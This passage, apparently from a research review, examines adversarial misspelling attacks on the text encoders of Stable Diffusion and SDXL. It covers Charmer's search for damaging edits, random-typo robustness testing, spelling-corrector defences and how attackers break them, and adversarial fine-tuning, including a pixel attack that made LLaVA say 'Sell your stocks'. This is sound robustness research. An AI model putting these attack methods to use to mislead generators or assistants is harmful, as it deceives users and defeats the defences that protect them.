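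Keeping a word's first and last letters preserves the parts that may help readers most. But in Zhao and colleagues' model of human typing, errors are more common in the middle and at the end of words than at the beginning, so a rule that keeps the last letter excludes errors that people often make.

The length rule prevents the attacker from editing half the words in the red-ball prompt, including "red" and "sky". This is sensible, since an edit leaves little of a three-letter word intact. But the rule allows edits to words of at least four letters, including "bear", "stop", "surf" and "ball".

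Limiting each word to one edit stops the attacker from changing a word until it is unrecognizable, which *CAHS-Attack* could do to "pig" with three replacements. The limit does little to prevent new words, since a single edit is often enough to turn one word into another.

Allowing only letters has the side effect of pushing the attacker towards edits that can make new words. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) let Charmer use any character that appeared in their test data, its most common edits were inserted punctuation marks, such as brackets, commas and question marks. A comma inserted inside a word almost never makes a new word.

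All five rules together would still allow "bananas" to become "bandanas", because the edit inserts a single lower-case letter in the middle of a long word, and the keyboard rule covers only replacements. The rules could therefore be useful alongside a dictionary check, but they can't replace it.

These restrictions would probably weaken an attack only slightly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) tested Charmer on film reviews, allowing it up to ten edits to change a classifier's verdict. It succeeded on every review, with an average of 1.47 edits. When it could use only lower-case English letters and had to avoid first and last letters, short words and repeated edits to a word, it still succeeded on 96.65% of reviews, with an average of 1.86 edits. The text encoder of a text-to-image model may respond differently, but the classifier's weakness clearly did not depend on strange symbols. The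 restrictions matter much more when a spelling corrector protects the classifier, because some correctors rely on attacks obeying them.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) object that these rules protect the meaning of every word, which sentence classification doesn't require. A negative review is still negative after one adjective becomes unreadable. This argument is weaker for image prompts, where losing one noun can remove the main subject. The 2025 study therefore applies the no-new-words rule to image generation and image search but not to text classification, where changing "bear" to "beer" rarely changes a news story's category.

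### Whether people can read the result

Most readers would probably recognise "!rizzly bear", because six of the seven letters in "grizzly" remain and "bear" helps them guess the word. There is little direct evidence on edits of this kind, though. Pruthi and colleagues justify their rules by citing Rawlinson (1976) and Davis (2003), who found that people can understand text with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stay in place. That finding doesn't cover "!rizzly", because a symbol has replaced the first letter, whereas jumbling keeps every letter.

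Some edits that pass the dictionary check are harder for a reader to undo. "A scop sign" is one edit away from both "A stop sign" and "A shop sign", and both are ordinary things to picture. The post in the caption slightly favours the stop sign, but a reader could easily guess wrong. If the generator draws a shop sign, the encoder has not clearly failed.

Jones and colleagues describe the same ambiguity with "aut", which could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". The string "bsll" is also ambiguous because it is one edit from "ball", "bell", "bill" and "bull". In "A red bsll on green grass under a blue sky", "ball" is the most likely reading, but "bull" would also fit.

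Context usually settles such cases, but an attacker with two edits can damage the context too. On its own, "waze" might come from "wave", "maze" or "haze". After "a person riding a surf board on a", only "wave" makes sense. But the attack also changed "surf" to "smurf", which removed the best clue. Readers can probably still infer "wave" from "riding" and "board", but with more effort than if only one of the words had been changed.

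Readability seems to depend more on the type of edit than on whether the edit looks natural. "toge,ther" is an unlikely typo, but it keeps all eight letters in order and is easy to read. Replacing a letter removes information. Replacing a space, as in "woodenitable", hides the boundary between two words, and one of the study's prompts does this twice: "Avwomanastands in the dining area at the table." The word count allows both of those edits. A limit on pixel difference, as in *Character As Pixels*, favours easily read edits such as "br0wn" for "brown".

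Automatic measures of language are a poor substitute for readers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) show this with perplexity, which measures how much a text surprises a language model:

| Sentence | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

Any perplexity limit loose enough to allow the harmless typo would also allow the sentence with the opposite meaning. Requiring similar embeddings would not help either if they came from the encoder under attack, because the attack works by making them differ.

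Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) inspected their image prompts themselves and concluded that the rule preserves meaning except in a few uncommon words. People who know the original caption are likely to find the altered one easier to read than strangers would. A fairer test would show strangers only the altered caption, ask them to write down what it was meant to say, and count an attack only if most of them recovered the objects and their colours. Strangers could probably read "8hree teddy bears" but might not be able to work out "A scop sign".

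## Searching for the worst one or two typos

Charmer, the attack that turned "grizzly bear" into "!rizzly bear", tries thousands of edits on each text and keeps the most damaging one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) built it to fool language classifiers, such as models that sort news stories by topic. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) later used it on the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

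### One operation for every edit

Charmer handles insertion, deletion and replacement as a single operation. It first adds an empty slot before, between and after the characters. With "_" for an empty slot, "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_", which has 11 positions. The attack changes one position and then removes all empty slots.

| Position | Old content | New content | Result | Type of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
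| 4 | e | a | Hallo | replacement |
| 6 | l | empty | Helo | deletion |
| 11 | empty | o | Helloo | insertion |

Different choices can give the same text. For example, emptying position 8 also produces "Helo", because it deletes the other "l".

This makes the possible edits easy to count. A text $S$ with $|S|$ characters has $2|S|+1$ positions, and each position can hold any character from the alphabet $\Gamma$ or nothing. The number of texts within one edit is therefore at most

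$$(2|S|+1)\,(|\Gamma|+1)$$

The 43-character prompt about the red ball therefore has 87 positions. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 87 × 101 = 8,787 combinations. Of these, 87 leave the prompt as it was and 46 duplicate another edit, which leaves 8,654 different misspellings. (The alphabets in the 2024 study ranged from 55 to 233 characters, because the attack used only characters that appeared in each dataset.)

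For $k$ edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues give the upper bound

$$(|\Gamma|+1)^k\,\big(2(|S|+k)-1\big)^k$$

With two edits, this comes to 101² × 89², or about 81 million texts. A computer encoding a thousand texts per second would need most of a day to check them all for this one prompt.

### The shortcut

Charmer avoids most of this work by first finding the positions where an edit is likely to matter:

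1. Put a space in each position in turn and measure the damage. If the position already holds a space, delete it.
2. Keep the $n$ positions where this test did the most damage.
3. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet, and also try leaving the position empty.
4. Keep the most damaging text. If the budget allows another edit, start again from that text.

With $n=20$, finding the first edit to the ball prompt takes 87 + 20 × 101 = 2,107 evaluations, about a quarter of the full count. The formula in the 2025 study leaves out deletion and gives 2,087. Finding two edits takes about 4,200 evaluations instead of up to 81 million.

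For a classifier, the search measures damage as the score of the best wrong answer minus the score of the right one, and it stops once the wrong answer scores higher. For an image generator, the search lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, as the query-free attack does. Because there is no wrong answer to mark success, this search uses its whole budget.

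Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) tested values of $n$ from 1 to 70 on film reviews averaging 214 positions, with one edit allowed, and chose $n=20$. The success rate rose with $n$, but only slightly beyond 20. Picking the same number of positions at random worked much worse than ranking them, and the ranking added only about a quarter of a second.

Charmer also re-ranks the positions after every edit. Some earlier character-level attacks ranked them only once, even though the first edit can change which part of the text matters most.

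On news stories from the AG-News collection, Charmer fooled a classifier based on the language model BERT 98.51% of the time, with 3.68 edits on average. A version that used gradients succeeded 86.94% of the time and needed 7.33 edits. This version, like the gradient version of the query-free attack, optimised a blend of candidates and then had to select a single text. It was only slightly faster, at 8.15 seconds per text compared with 8.74.

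### What the search can miss

The first weak point is testing positions with a space. CLIP's tokenizer ignores extra spaces, so a space inserted at the edge of a word changes nothing and the position looks harmless, even though a letter there could do damage, for instance by turning "ball" into "ballx". In the ball prompt, this affects 21 of the 87 positions: the slots on both sides of the nine spaces, the two ends, and the slot before the full stop.

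The published examples fit this explanation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) print ten COCO captions, each with two edits for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two for SDXL. With the original encoders, none of these 40 edits adds a character at the start or end of a word. This could also be because such additions do less damage than edits inside a word.

Charmer's second weakness is that it is greedy. It chooses the best first edit without considering the second, and it never undoes an edit. Suppose edit A alone lowers the similarity to 0.60, B alone to 0.75, and C alone to 0.80. Charmer starts with A and might reach 0.45 with its second edit. It would miss the combination of B and C even if that pair lowered the similarity to 0.35.

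A greedy search could easily overlook the most damaging pair of typos when a caption mentions the same thing twice. One COCO caption reads "a male tennis player in white shorts is playing tennis". Misspelling only one "tennis" may achieve little because the other remains, even if misspelling both would remove the sport from the picture. Charmer changed the caption to "a male ten=is player in white shor?ts is playing tennis", leaving the second "tennis" intact. It is unknown whether misspelling both would have done more damage.

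Other searches can revise their earlier choices. The genetic stage of the attack by Xia and colleagues, for example, can restore an altered letter and change a different one. Greedy search did much worse than a genetic algorithm in the original query-free study, but there it had to fill five fixed slots at the end of the prompt, whereas Charmer can choose where to edit.

A search like Charmer's can find a damaging edit but can't rule one out, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the one it finds. When only one edit is allowed, researchers can check every possible edited version of a text, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did for 100 news stories in their 2025 study. This soon becomes impractical with more edits.

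Guaranteeing that no small edit will change a model's answer requires a different method. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated a limit on how much one edit can change a classifier's scores. If the right answer leads by 5 points and each edit can reduce the lead by at most 2, no two edits can change the answer. On AG-News, they guaranteed a correct answer for 38.80% of texts under one edit and 13.93% under two. Their method works for convolutional classifiers, which are simpler than CLIP's text encoder, so it doesn't provide this guarantee for image generators.

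### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL

Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) ran Charmer with $n=20$ on captions from the COCO validation set, under the rule against new English words. SDXL pairs Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder with a much larger one, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14, so for SDXL the attack lowered the similarity averaged over both encoders. The generators then produced images from the altered captions, and a separate CLIP model scored those images against the original captions.

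The table shows the averages, with the standard deviation of the CLIPScore in brackets.

| Edits | SD 1.5: text similarity | SD 1.5: CLIPScore | SDXL: text similarity | SDXL: CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 31.50 (2.87) | 1.00 | 31.90 (2.84) |
| 1 | 0.56 | 27.53 (4.52) | 0.68 | 28.33 (4.11) |
| 2 | 0.33 | 22.96 (5.79) | 0.48 | 24.65 (5.25) |
| 3 | 0.20 | 19.45 (5.86) | 0.34 | 21.45 (5.70) |
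| 4 | 0.13 | 17.42 (5.68) | 0.26 | 19.07 (5.60) |

A single edit lowers the score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by about four points, and two edits lower it by eight and a half. The fourth edit lowers it by only two more points, probably because many pictures already have little to do with their captions by then.

The CLIP similarity between Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures and the photographs that the captions describe also fell, from 73.31 to 57.21 after two edits. The share of pictures that triggered the model's filter for sexual and other unsafe content rose from 0.64% to 2.16% after two edits and 2.70% after four, although COCO captions describe everyday scenes.

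Some of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed subject entirely after two edits. Besides the lizard that replaced a woman on skis, there are these examples:

| What the caption describes | Altered words | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| a grizzly bear in front of grass | "griezly" and "g?rass" | a footballer |
| people posing for a group photo | "pzople" and "ph6oto" | an image involving a gun |

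The first example is more surprising because the attack left the word "bear" intact. It misspelled a word describing the bear and a word for the background, and the generator left the bear out of the picture. So spelling the main noun correctly does not guarantee that the object it names will appear.

SDXL failed in similar ways. Two of the first five captions produced pictures that did not match the originals at all. One altered caption read "A woma8 stands in the jining area at the table." The other began "A stop gign is mountedpupside-down".

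Few of these edits look like ordinary typing errors, so the results describe the worst typos rather than common ones. In the ten examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10 of the 20 edits insert a character inside a word, and nine of those characters are digits or symbols. CLIP's tokenizer separates digits and symbols from letters, so "g?rass" becomes at least three tokens, whereas a misspelling made only of letters might be split into larger pieces.

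### What an average score hides

The averages are precise. With one picture for each of the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set, chance would move an average by only about 0.08 points. But a user who mistypes one prompt can't tell from the average whether that picture will be wrong.

The standard deviations suggest that some pictures lost more points than others. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the standard deviation roughly doubled after two edits, from 2.87 to 5.79. It would have stayed near 2.87 if every picture had lost the same eight and a half points.

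At the opposite extreme, the edits may have ruined some pictures completely and left the rest untouched. If a ruined picture scores 17.42, the four-edit average, about 61% of the pictures would have to be ruined to give the observed average, and the spread would be about 7.4. The actual spread lies between the values for the two possibilities, which suggests that the attack ruined some pictures, partly damaged many others and left some nearly intact.

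This calculation is rough because it assumes that ruined pictures vary as much among themselves as normal ones do. Some of the spread also comes from the choice of seed.

Counting how often two typos remove the subject from the picture would be more useful. In their examples, Abad Rocamora and colleagues mark whether each picture matches the original fully, partly or not at all. People could do the same for a few hundred random captions, since the first captions in the dataset are too few to estimate the rate.

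### Do SDXL's two encoders help?

A second encoder might protect the picture in two ways. An edit that confuses one encoder might leave the other mostly unaffected, and the generator might then rely on the better signal. The COCO results seem to support this a little, since SDXL lost fewer points than Stable Diffusion 1.5 at every number of edits. The advantage disappears on Flickr30k, the other set of captions in the study:

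| Captions and edits | Drop in CLIPScore, SD 1.5 | Drop in CLIPScore, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, one edit | 3.97 | 3.57 |
| COCO, two edits | 8.54 | 7.25 |
| Flickr30k, one edit | 2.55 | 2.61 |
| Flickr30k, two edits | 5.56 | 5.55 |

Both models did better on Flickr30k than on COCO, perhaps because Flickr30k captions are longer, so two edits damage a smaller part of the description. The ten Flickr30k examples are about 50% longer than the ten from COCO. SDXL did no better than the older model.

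On Flickr30k, two edits lowered the average text similarity to 0.58 for SDXL and 0.42 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which seems to favour SDXL. A plausible reason is that one edit can't be the worst choice for both of SDXL's encoders at once. However, the two figures come from different sets of encoders, and the same similarity may mean a smaller change in one encoder than in another.

On COCO, SDXL's higher similarity protected its pictures less than one might expect. Three edits to SDXL's captions gave almost the same similarity as two edits to Stable Diffusion 1.5's (0.34 and 0.33), but SDXL's pictures scored lower (21.45 compared with 22.96). These results show no sign that SDXL's generator handles a damaged embedding better.

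The two encoders also share a weakness because they use the same token vocabulary. If an edit breaks "grass" into fragments, both encoders receive those fragments instead of the intact word, though they may interpret them differently.

A second encoder may help more when the attacker doesn't know about it. In the 2024 study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues created misspellings to fool one classifier and tried them on others. On AG-News, the misspellings fooled the other classifiers at most 9.77% of the time, although the highest rate on any dataset was 55.48%. An attacker who knows only one of SDXL's encoders might therefore do less damage. But the classifiers did not all use the same tokenizer, so the figures may overstate the protection. Both of SDXL's encoders are public in any case, and the attack on SDXL targeted them together.

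Comparing whole generators can't show whether one text encoder compensates when the other misreads a typo, because SDXL also has a larger image network and different training. A better experiment would use SDXL alone and give the misspelled caption to one encoder and the correct caption to the other. If the pictures stayed correct, the encoder with the correct caption would be compensating for the other.

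## Random typos and spelling correctors

Charmer's results describe the worst typos and give little indication of how often an accidental typo spoils an image. The difference between worst-case and accidental typos also matters for defences, because a spelling corrector could help ordinary users a lot and still fail against an attacker.

### Measuring robustness to random typos

*ProTIP* introduced a method for estimating how often a random typo leaves the pictures essentially unchanged. It calls this quantity the prompt's probabilistic robustness:

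$$R(S)=\sum_{S':\;\cos(f(S),f(S'))\ge\gamma}\Pr(S')\,I(S')$$

Here $\Pr(S')$ is the chance that random typing errors turn the prompt $S$ into $S'$. $I(S')$ is 1 if both prompts produce the same distribution of images and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out any $S'$ whose CLIP text embedding has a similarity to that of $S$ below a threshold $\gamma$.

To generate typos, the method misspells a set share of the words, either 10% or 20%. In a ten-word prompt, that means one or two words. It picks one of five kinds of error at random, which the study illustrates with "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass":

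| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Insert a letter | dog → daog |
| Substitute a letter | red → rad |
| Swap two letters | grass → garss |
| Delete a letter | ball → bll |
| Hit a neighbouring key | white → whote |

The threshold $\gamma$ is meant to exclude edits that change the meaning, such as "ball" to "bell". But it relies on CLIP's text encoder, so if that encoder encodes "garss" very differently from "grass", the method may discard the typo as a change of meaning. The filter could therefore remove some of the most damaging typos and make the generator look more robust than it is.

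People can check meaning without this circularity. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022), ten people judged randomly altered pairs of pictures and captions, and on average they considered 99% of the pairs still matched.

### Deciding whether one typo did harm

To label a typo, the method generates pictures from the original and the misspelled prompt and scores them all against the original text with CLIPScore. The typo counts as adversarial if the misspelled prompt's pictures score significantly lower on average in a one-sided statistical test.

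Generating pictures is slow, so the test runs in up to five rounds of about 12 pictures per prompt and stops early if the result is clear. The table shows the stopping rules, with the drop in average score measured in standard deviations.

| Pictures per prompt so far | Adversarial if the drop is above | Harmless if the drop is below |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
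| 47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A negative drop means that the misspelled prompt's pictures scored slightly better. The thresholds for calling a typo adversarial are strict because each of the five checks of the data could produce a false alarm. Together, the thresholds keep the overall false-alarm rate to 5%. The design has a 30% chance of missing a drop of half a standard deviation.

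According to the study's design calculations, the sequential test needs 45 pictures on average, counting both prompts, when a typo has no effect. An ordinary test with the same error rates would need about 77, but the sequential test needs 118 in the worst case.

A typo labeled "harmless" may still lower the score, because the test counts every drop it fails to detect as no drop. The test could also flag up to 5% of typos even if none had any effect. CLIPScore adds some noise too. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that slight changes to a picture moved the score by 0.74 on average and by as much as 7.30. Averaging over dozens of pictures should remove much of this noise, but it can't reveal errors that CLIPScore overlooks.

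### Deciding how many typos to test

A prompt has too many possible typos to test them all, so the method tests a random sample and calculates how far the result could be from the true share. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If the tester fixes the number of typos $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1-\sigma$ the sample share is within

$$\varepsilon_{\text{fixed}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\sigma)}{2n}}$$

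of the true share. But nobody knows in advance how many typos will be enough. *ProTIP* therefore uses an adaptive version, which lets the tester check the result after every typo and stop at any point:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{adaptive}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\ln(24/\sigma)/1.8}{n}}$$

Suppose we test 200 random typos in the prompt about the red ball and find that 184, or 92%, are harmless. For 95% confidence, we set $\sigma=0.05$. With a fixed sample, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40/400}\approx0.096$, so at that confidence level at least 82.4% of all typos are harmless.

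For the adaptive bound, $\log_{1.1}200$ is about 55.6, so the first term is $0.6\times\ln 56.6\approx2.42$. The second is $\ln 480/1.8\approx3.43$. The margin is $\sqrt{5.85/200}\approx0.171$, so the guaranteed rate is only 74.9%. This margin is wider than the fixed sample's because the adaptive test can stop at any time. If the target were 80%, the fixed sample would pass, but the adaptive test would have to continue to about 410 typos at the same success rate.

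The published results use narrower margins than this. In one example, the method verified a target of 80% after 78 typos. With natural logarithms, as in the formulas above, 78 typos are too few to verify that target at any confidence level, even if all of them are harmless. At 95% confidence, the method needs at least 146 typos.

The figure of 78 fits logarithms to base 10, and the derivatives in the study's appendix contain a factor of $\ln 10$, which also suggests base 10. But the inequality comes from powers of $e$, so it needs natural logarithms. The published tests therefore stopped too early to support the stated guarantee, although this does not affect the measured shares of harmless typos.

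### How often random typos changed the pictures

*ProTIP* tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, on captions from COCO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 typos in one caption were harmless when 10% of the words were misspelled.

That caption was more robust than most. For 36 random captions, the study reports how many typos the test classified in each of the first four rounds. The ranges below come from adding up these counts, assuming 400 typos per caption as in the single example. The upper end of each range counts every typo that reached the fifth round as adversarial.

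| Model | Words misspelled | Typos labelled adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10% | 26–34% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20% | 41–49% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10% | 27–37% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 10% | 28–35% |

Misspelling about one word in ten made the pictures measurably worse roughly three times in ten. The test can detect a drop of less than half a standard deviation, which a user might never notice, so this figure is not the share of pictures that were ruined. The three models did about equally well, and results varied much more between captions than between models.

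For the single caption, the test labelled 246 of the 400 typos (62%) harmless in the first round, although its design predicts only 44% even when typos have no effect. This may be because the researchers compared every typo with the same few pictures from the original prompt, and those pictures happened to score low. If so, the low scores would have shifted many labels at once, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover that kind of error.

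The method also requires many pictures. Testing a typo took an average of about 25 pictures generated from the misspelled prompt, by the same calculation as in the table, and a typical run tested 50 to 350 typos. Verifying a single prompt could therefore take about 1,300 to 8,900 pictures. The researchers left out commercial generators such as DALL-E 3 because of the number of queries.

The method also picks letters and error types without regard to how often people make each mistake, so the true rate for people typing prompts may be lower than three in ten.

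Other studies of random errors provide less information about typos specifically. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) applied 23 kinds of text corruption to 1,000 captions chosen for being hard to handle, and averaged the results across all 23 kinds. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), which presents a training method for image generators, includes misspelled prompts among its models' failures, but only as examples.

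### Average noise and the worst case

Probabilistic robustness is an average over typos, whereas an attack such as Charmer looks for the minimum:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(S)=\min_{S'} I(S')$$

A prompt can do well on the first measure and fail the second. If 80% of typos are harmless, a person who makes one mistake will usually get the right picture, but an attacker who tries 20 typos at random will find a harmful one almost 99% of the time. Even if 99.9% were harmless, the red-ball prompt would have eight or nine harmful misspellings among the 8,654 that are one edit away, and a good search would probably find one.

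Training on random typos may do little to protect a model against an attacker. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews with random typos, then attacked it with the most damaging single-character edit they could find. It classified 41.0% of reviews correctly, compared with 45.8% for a version trained without the typos.

### Spelling checkers in front of an image generator

The simplest defence is to correct the prompt before the encoder receives it. *ProTIP* compared three free tools on Stable Diffusion: Autocorrect, Pyspellchecker and Gramformer, which also corrects grammar. Autocorrect gave the best overall results on 36 random captions. On the study's example caption, all three tools could make the generator more robust.

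This test favoured the tools because most of the typos were single-letter slips, which spelling checkers are built to fix, and none were chosen to fool them. It measured how well the tools repaired misspelled captions but not how often they spoiled correct ones, which matters for prompts with unusual names.

Spelling checkers also have trouble with errors that produce real words. *TextBugger* (2018), a study of attacks on text classifiers, tested a commercial spelling service that takes context into account, and the service corrected fewer than 10% of the edits that replaced a word with a similar one. "A red bell on green grass" would probably go uncorrected too, since nothing in it is misspelled.

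### A corrector that predicts each word

Pruthi and colleagues built a stronger corrector, a small neural network that processes a whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears between them. "Ball" and "blal" have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has no effect. When an inner letter is replaced, as in "bsll", the network has to use the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence.

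The network was trained on deliberately misspelled film reviews and has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it does not recognise a word, the system can leave the word as typed, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

The table shows how these options performed when placed in front of a BERT model that predicts whether a film review is positive. Each attack used the most damaging edit that the search found.

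| Treatment of unknown words | Words wrongly corrected | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Leave as typed | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Ask the second network | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The second network made the fewest mistakes, but replacing unknown words with "a" gave the best protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain that if the corrector leaves unknown words as typed, every new misspelling gives the classifier a new input, and one of them may fool it. Replacing all unknown words with "a" leaves the attacker far fewer inputs to choose from.

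Replacing an unrecognized word with a neutral one such as "a" would work badly for image prompts, since "a red a on green grass" no longer mentions a ball. The corrector can also change correctly spelled words. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, using the neutral word lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the corrector changed names it did not know. Image prompts often contain names, including those of artists, places and film characters.

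### Grouping words that share a typo

Jones and colleagues' robust encodings sort the 100,000 most common words into groups and replace each word with the most common member of its group, rather than trying to recover the intended word. As a result, a word and its typos usually become the same input. A string that is not a typo of any known word becomes a blank.

Forming the groups involves a tradeoff between stability and fidelity. Stability means all typos of a word lead to the same group, and fidelity means different words remain distinguishable. "Ball", "bell", "bill" and "bull" can all turn into "bsll", so perfect stability requires putting them in one group. If they are kept apart for perfect fidelity, "bsll" can be grouped with only one of them.

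Jones and colleagues tested one version that maximises stability and another that balances the two. The balanced version starts with every word in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose combination most improves

$$\Phi=\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

They set $\gamma=0.3$ (a different quantity from the similarity threshold above). Common words count for more in both terms, so the objective penalizes merging two common words heavily and merging a rare word with a common one only lightly.

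The main benefit is a guarantee. Even the short review "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 permitted misspellings, but these collapse into a handful of encodings. A computer can check each encoding and establish whether any permitted misspelling changes the classifier's answer. Averaged over six language tasks, BERT's accuracy was:

| Defence | No attack | Under a limited search | Guaranteed for all permitted typos |
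|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | |
| Corrector of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% | |
| Robust encodings, balanced version | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The guarantee lowers accuracy on correctly spelled text by about ten points. The drop would probably be larger for an image generator, because merging "ball" with "bull" would make prompts that differ only in those words produce the same picture.

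### What happens when the attacker breaks the rules

Both defences rely on the attacker following the rules about letters and word length described earlier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by running Charmer against each defence, again with BERT and film reviews, and dropping one rule at a time. The table shows the share of reviews on which the attack succeeded.

| Rule dropped | Corrector | Robust encodings |
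|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Use only lower-case English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| Keep the first letter of a word | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Keep the last letter of a word | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Edit each word only once | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Leave words under four characters alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

The rise in the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09% applies only to robust encodings, and it came from allowing characters other than lower-case English letters. The spelling corrector was much weaker even under all five rules, where the attack succeeded on 70.34% of reviews.

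Allowing attackers one more kind of edit does so much damage because the encodings only recognise typos made by permitted edits. They recognise "grxass" as a typo of "grass" because adding a letter is permitted. Adding a question mark is not, so "gr?ass" would become a blank, and an attacker could erase the most important word in a review with one keystroke. Adding a space in the middle of a word isn't permitted either, although people often do it by accident.

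The low figure for repeated edits may be misleading. Two edits can also turn a word into a form the encodings don't cover, but the first edit alone often has no effect, so Charmer's greedy search can easily miss such a pair.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that these defences give a false sense of robustness and that adversarial training is more promising. That seems fair for the spelling corrector, but the guarantee of Jones and colleagues does hold for the typos it covers, and a developer could extend it by first deleting symbols inside words. The results for attacks that change a word's first or last letter would still stand, and ordinary typists also mistype those letters.

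### The missing test on image generators

These attacks on correctors all targeted text classifiers. No published study appears to have run a worst-case search against an image generator with a spelling corrector in front of it. The comparison in *ProTIP* comes closest, but it used only random typos.

Such a test would be fairly cheap with an encoder-only attack. With $W$ as the corrector and $f$ as the text encoder, the attacker would look for

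$$\min_{S'}\;\cos\big(f(W(S)),\,f(W(S'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')\le k$$

The attacker's search needs to include the spelling corrector $W$, because an attacker who knew about the corrector would choose different edits. Without $W$ in the search, the test would mostly measure whether the corrector can repair typos chosen for an unprotected encoder. Many of those look easy to repair. For example, deleting the question mark from "g?rass" restores the word.

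The classifier results don't show how such a test would turn out. Charmer could succeed by erasing one decisive adjective, and it could use up to ten edits. An attack on an image generator with one or two edits might do less damage, but a wrong correction could do more. If a corrector turned "A scop sign" into "A shop sign", the generator would receive a clear prompt for the wrong picture. Correctors that use the rest of the sentence should make fewer such mistakes, as might the language models that rewrite prompts for some newer generators.

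## Training a text encoder to ignore misspellings

A spelling corrector tries to repair the prompt before it reaches the text encoder, which stays as fragile as before. Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. It uses an attack to search for a damaging misspelling of each training caption, then trains the encoder to give that misspelling the same vector as the correctly spelled caption. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) were the first to do this for CLIP's text encoders, with a method called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). They took the training objective from work on images and mainly contributed an attack fast enough to run on every caption.

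### FARE, the version for images

Tiny changes to a picture can mislead CLIP's image encoder much as misspellings mislead its text encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP's image encoder to process pictures. They changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps, too little for anyone to notice, and made LLaVA reply with a sentence they had chosen, such as "Sell your stocks". For each of six such sentences, the attack worked on all 25 pictures they tried.

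They wanted to stop such attacks without retraining LLaVA, whose language model had learned to use the original encoder's output. Their method, FARE, fine-tunes a copy of the encoder and keeps the original for reference:

$$\min_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\big\lVert g_0(x_i)-g_\omega(x_i+\delta_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $g_0$ is the original encoder, $g_\omega$ is the copy being trained, and $\delta_i$ is a change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel to picture $x_i$. The inner maximum is the attack, which moves the copy's output as far as possible from the original's output for the clean picture. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the copy to reduce that distance.

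An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify ImageNet images correctly under attack. That preserves the distinctions between ImageNet's categories but lets the encoder distort everything else. TeCoA's loss also uses cosine similarity, so the length of an embedding can change, and LLaVA is sensitive to length. FARE avoids both problems because it needs no labels and compares whole vectors. The table shows results for pixel changes of up to 2/255, both in training and in the attacks. The captioning score, CIDEr, can exceed 100.

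| Image encoder | Average accuracy on 13 picture collections | Same, under attack | LLaVA captioning score on COCO | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 4.0 |
| TeCoA | 60.0% | 43.6% | 98.4 | 44.2 |
| FARE | 67.0% | 43.1% | 109.9 | 53.6 |

FARE lost about half as much accuracy on clean images as TeCoA did, while providing nearly the same protection. Training FARE took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

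Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that if the new embedding stays close to the old one, its cosine similarity with any caption stays close too. With $\psi(t)$ as the embedding of caption $t$,

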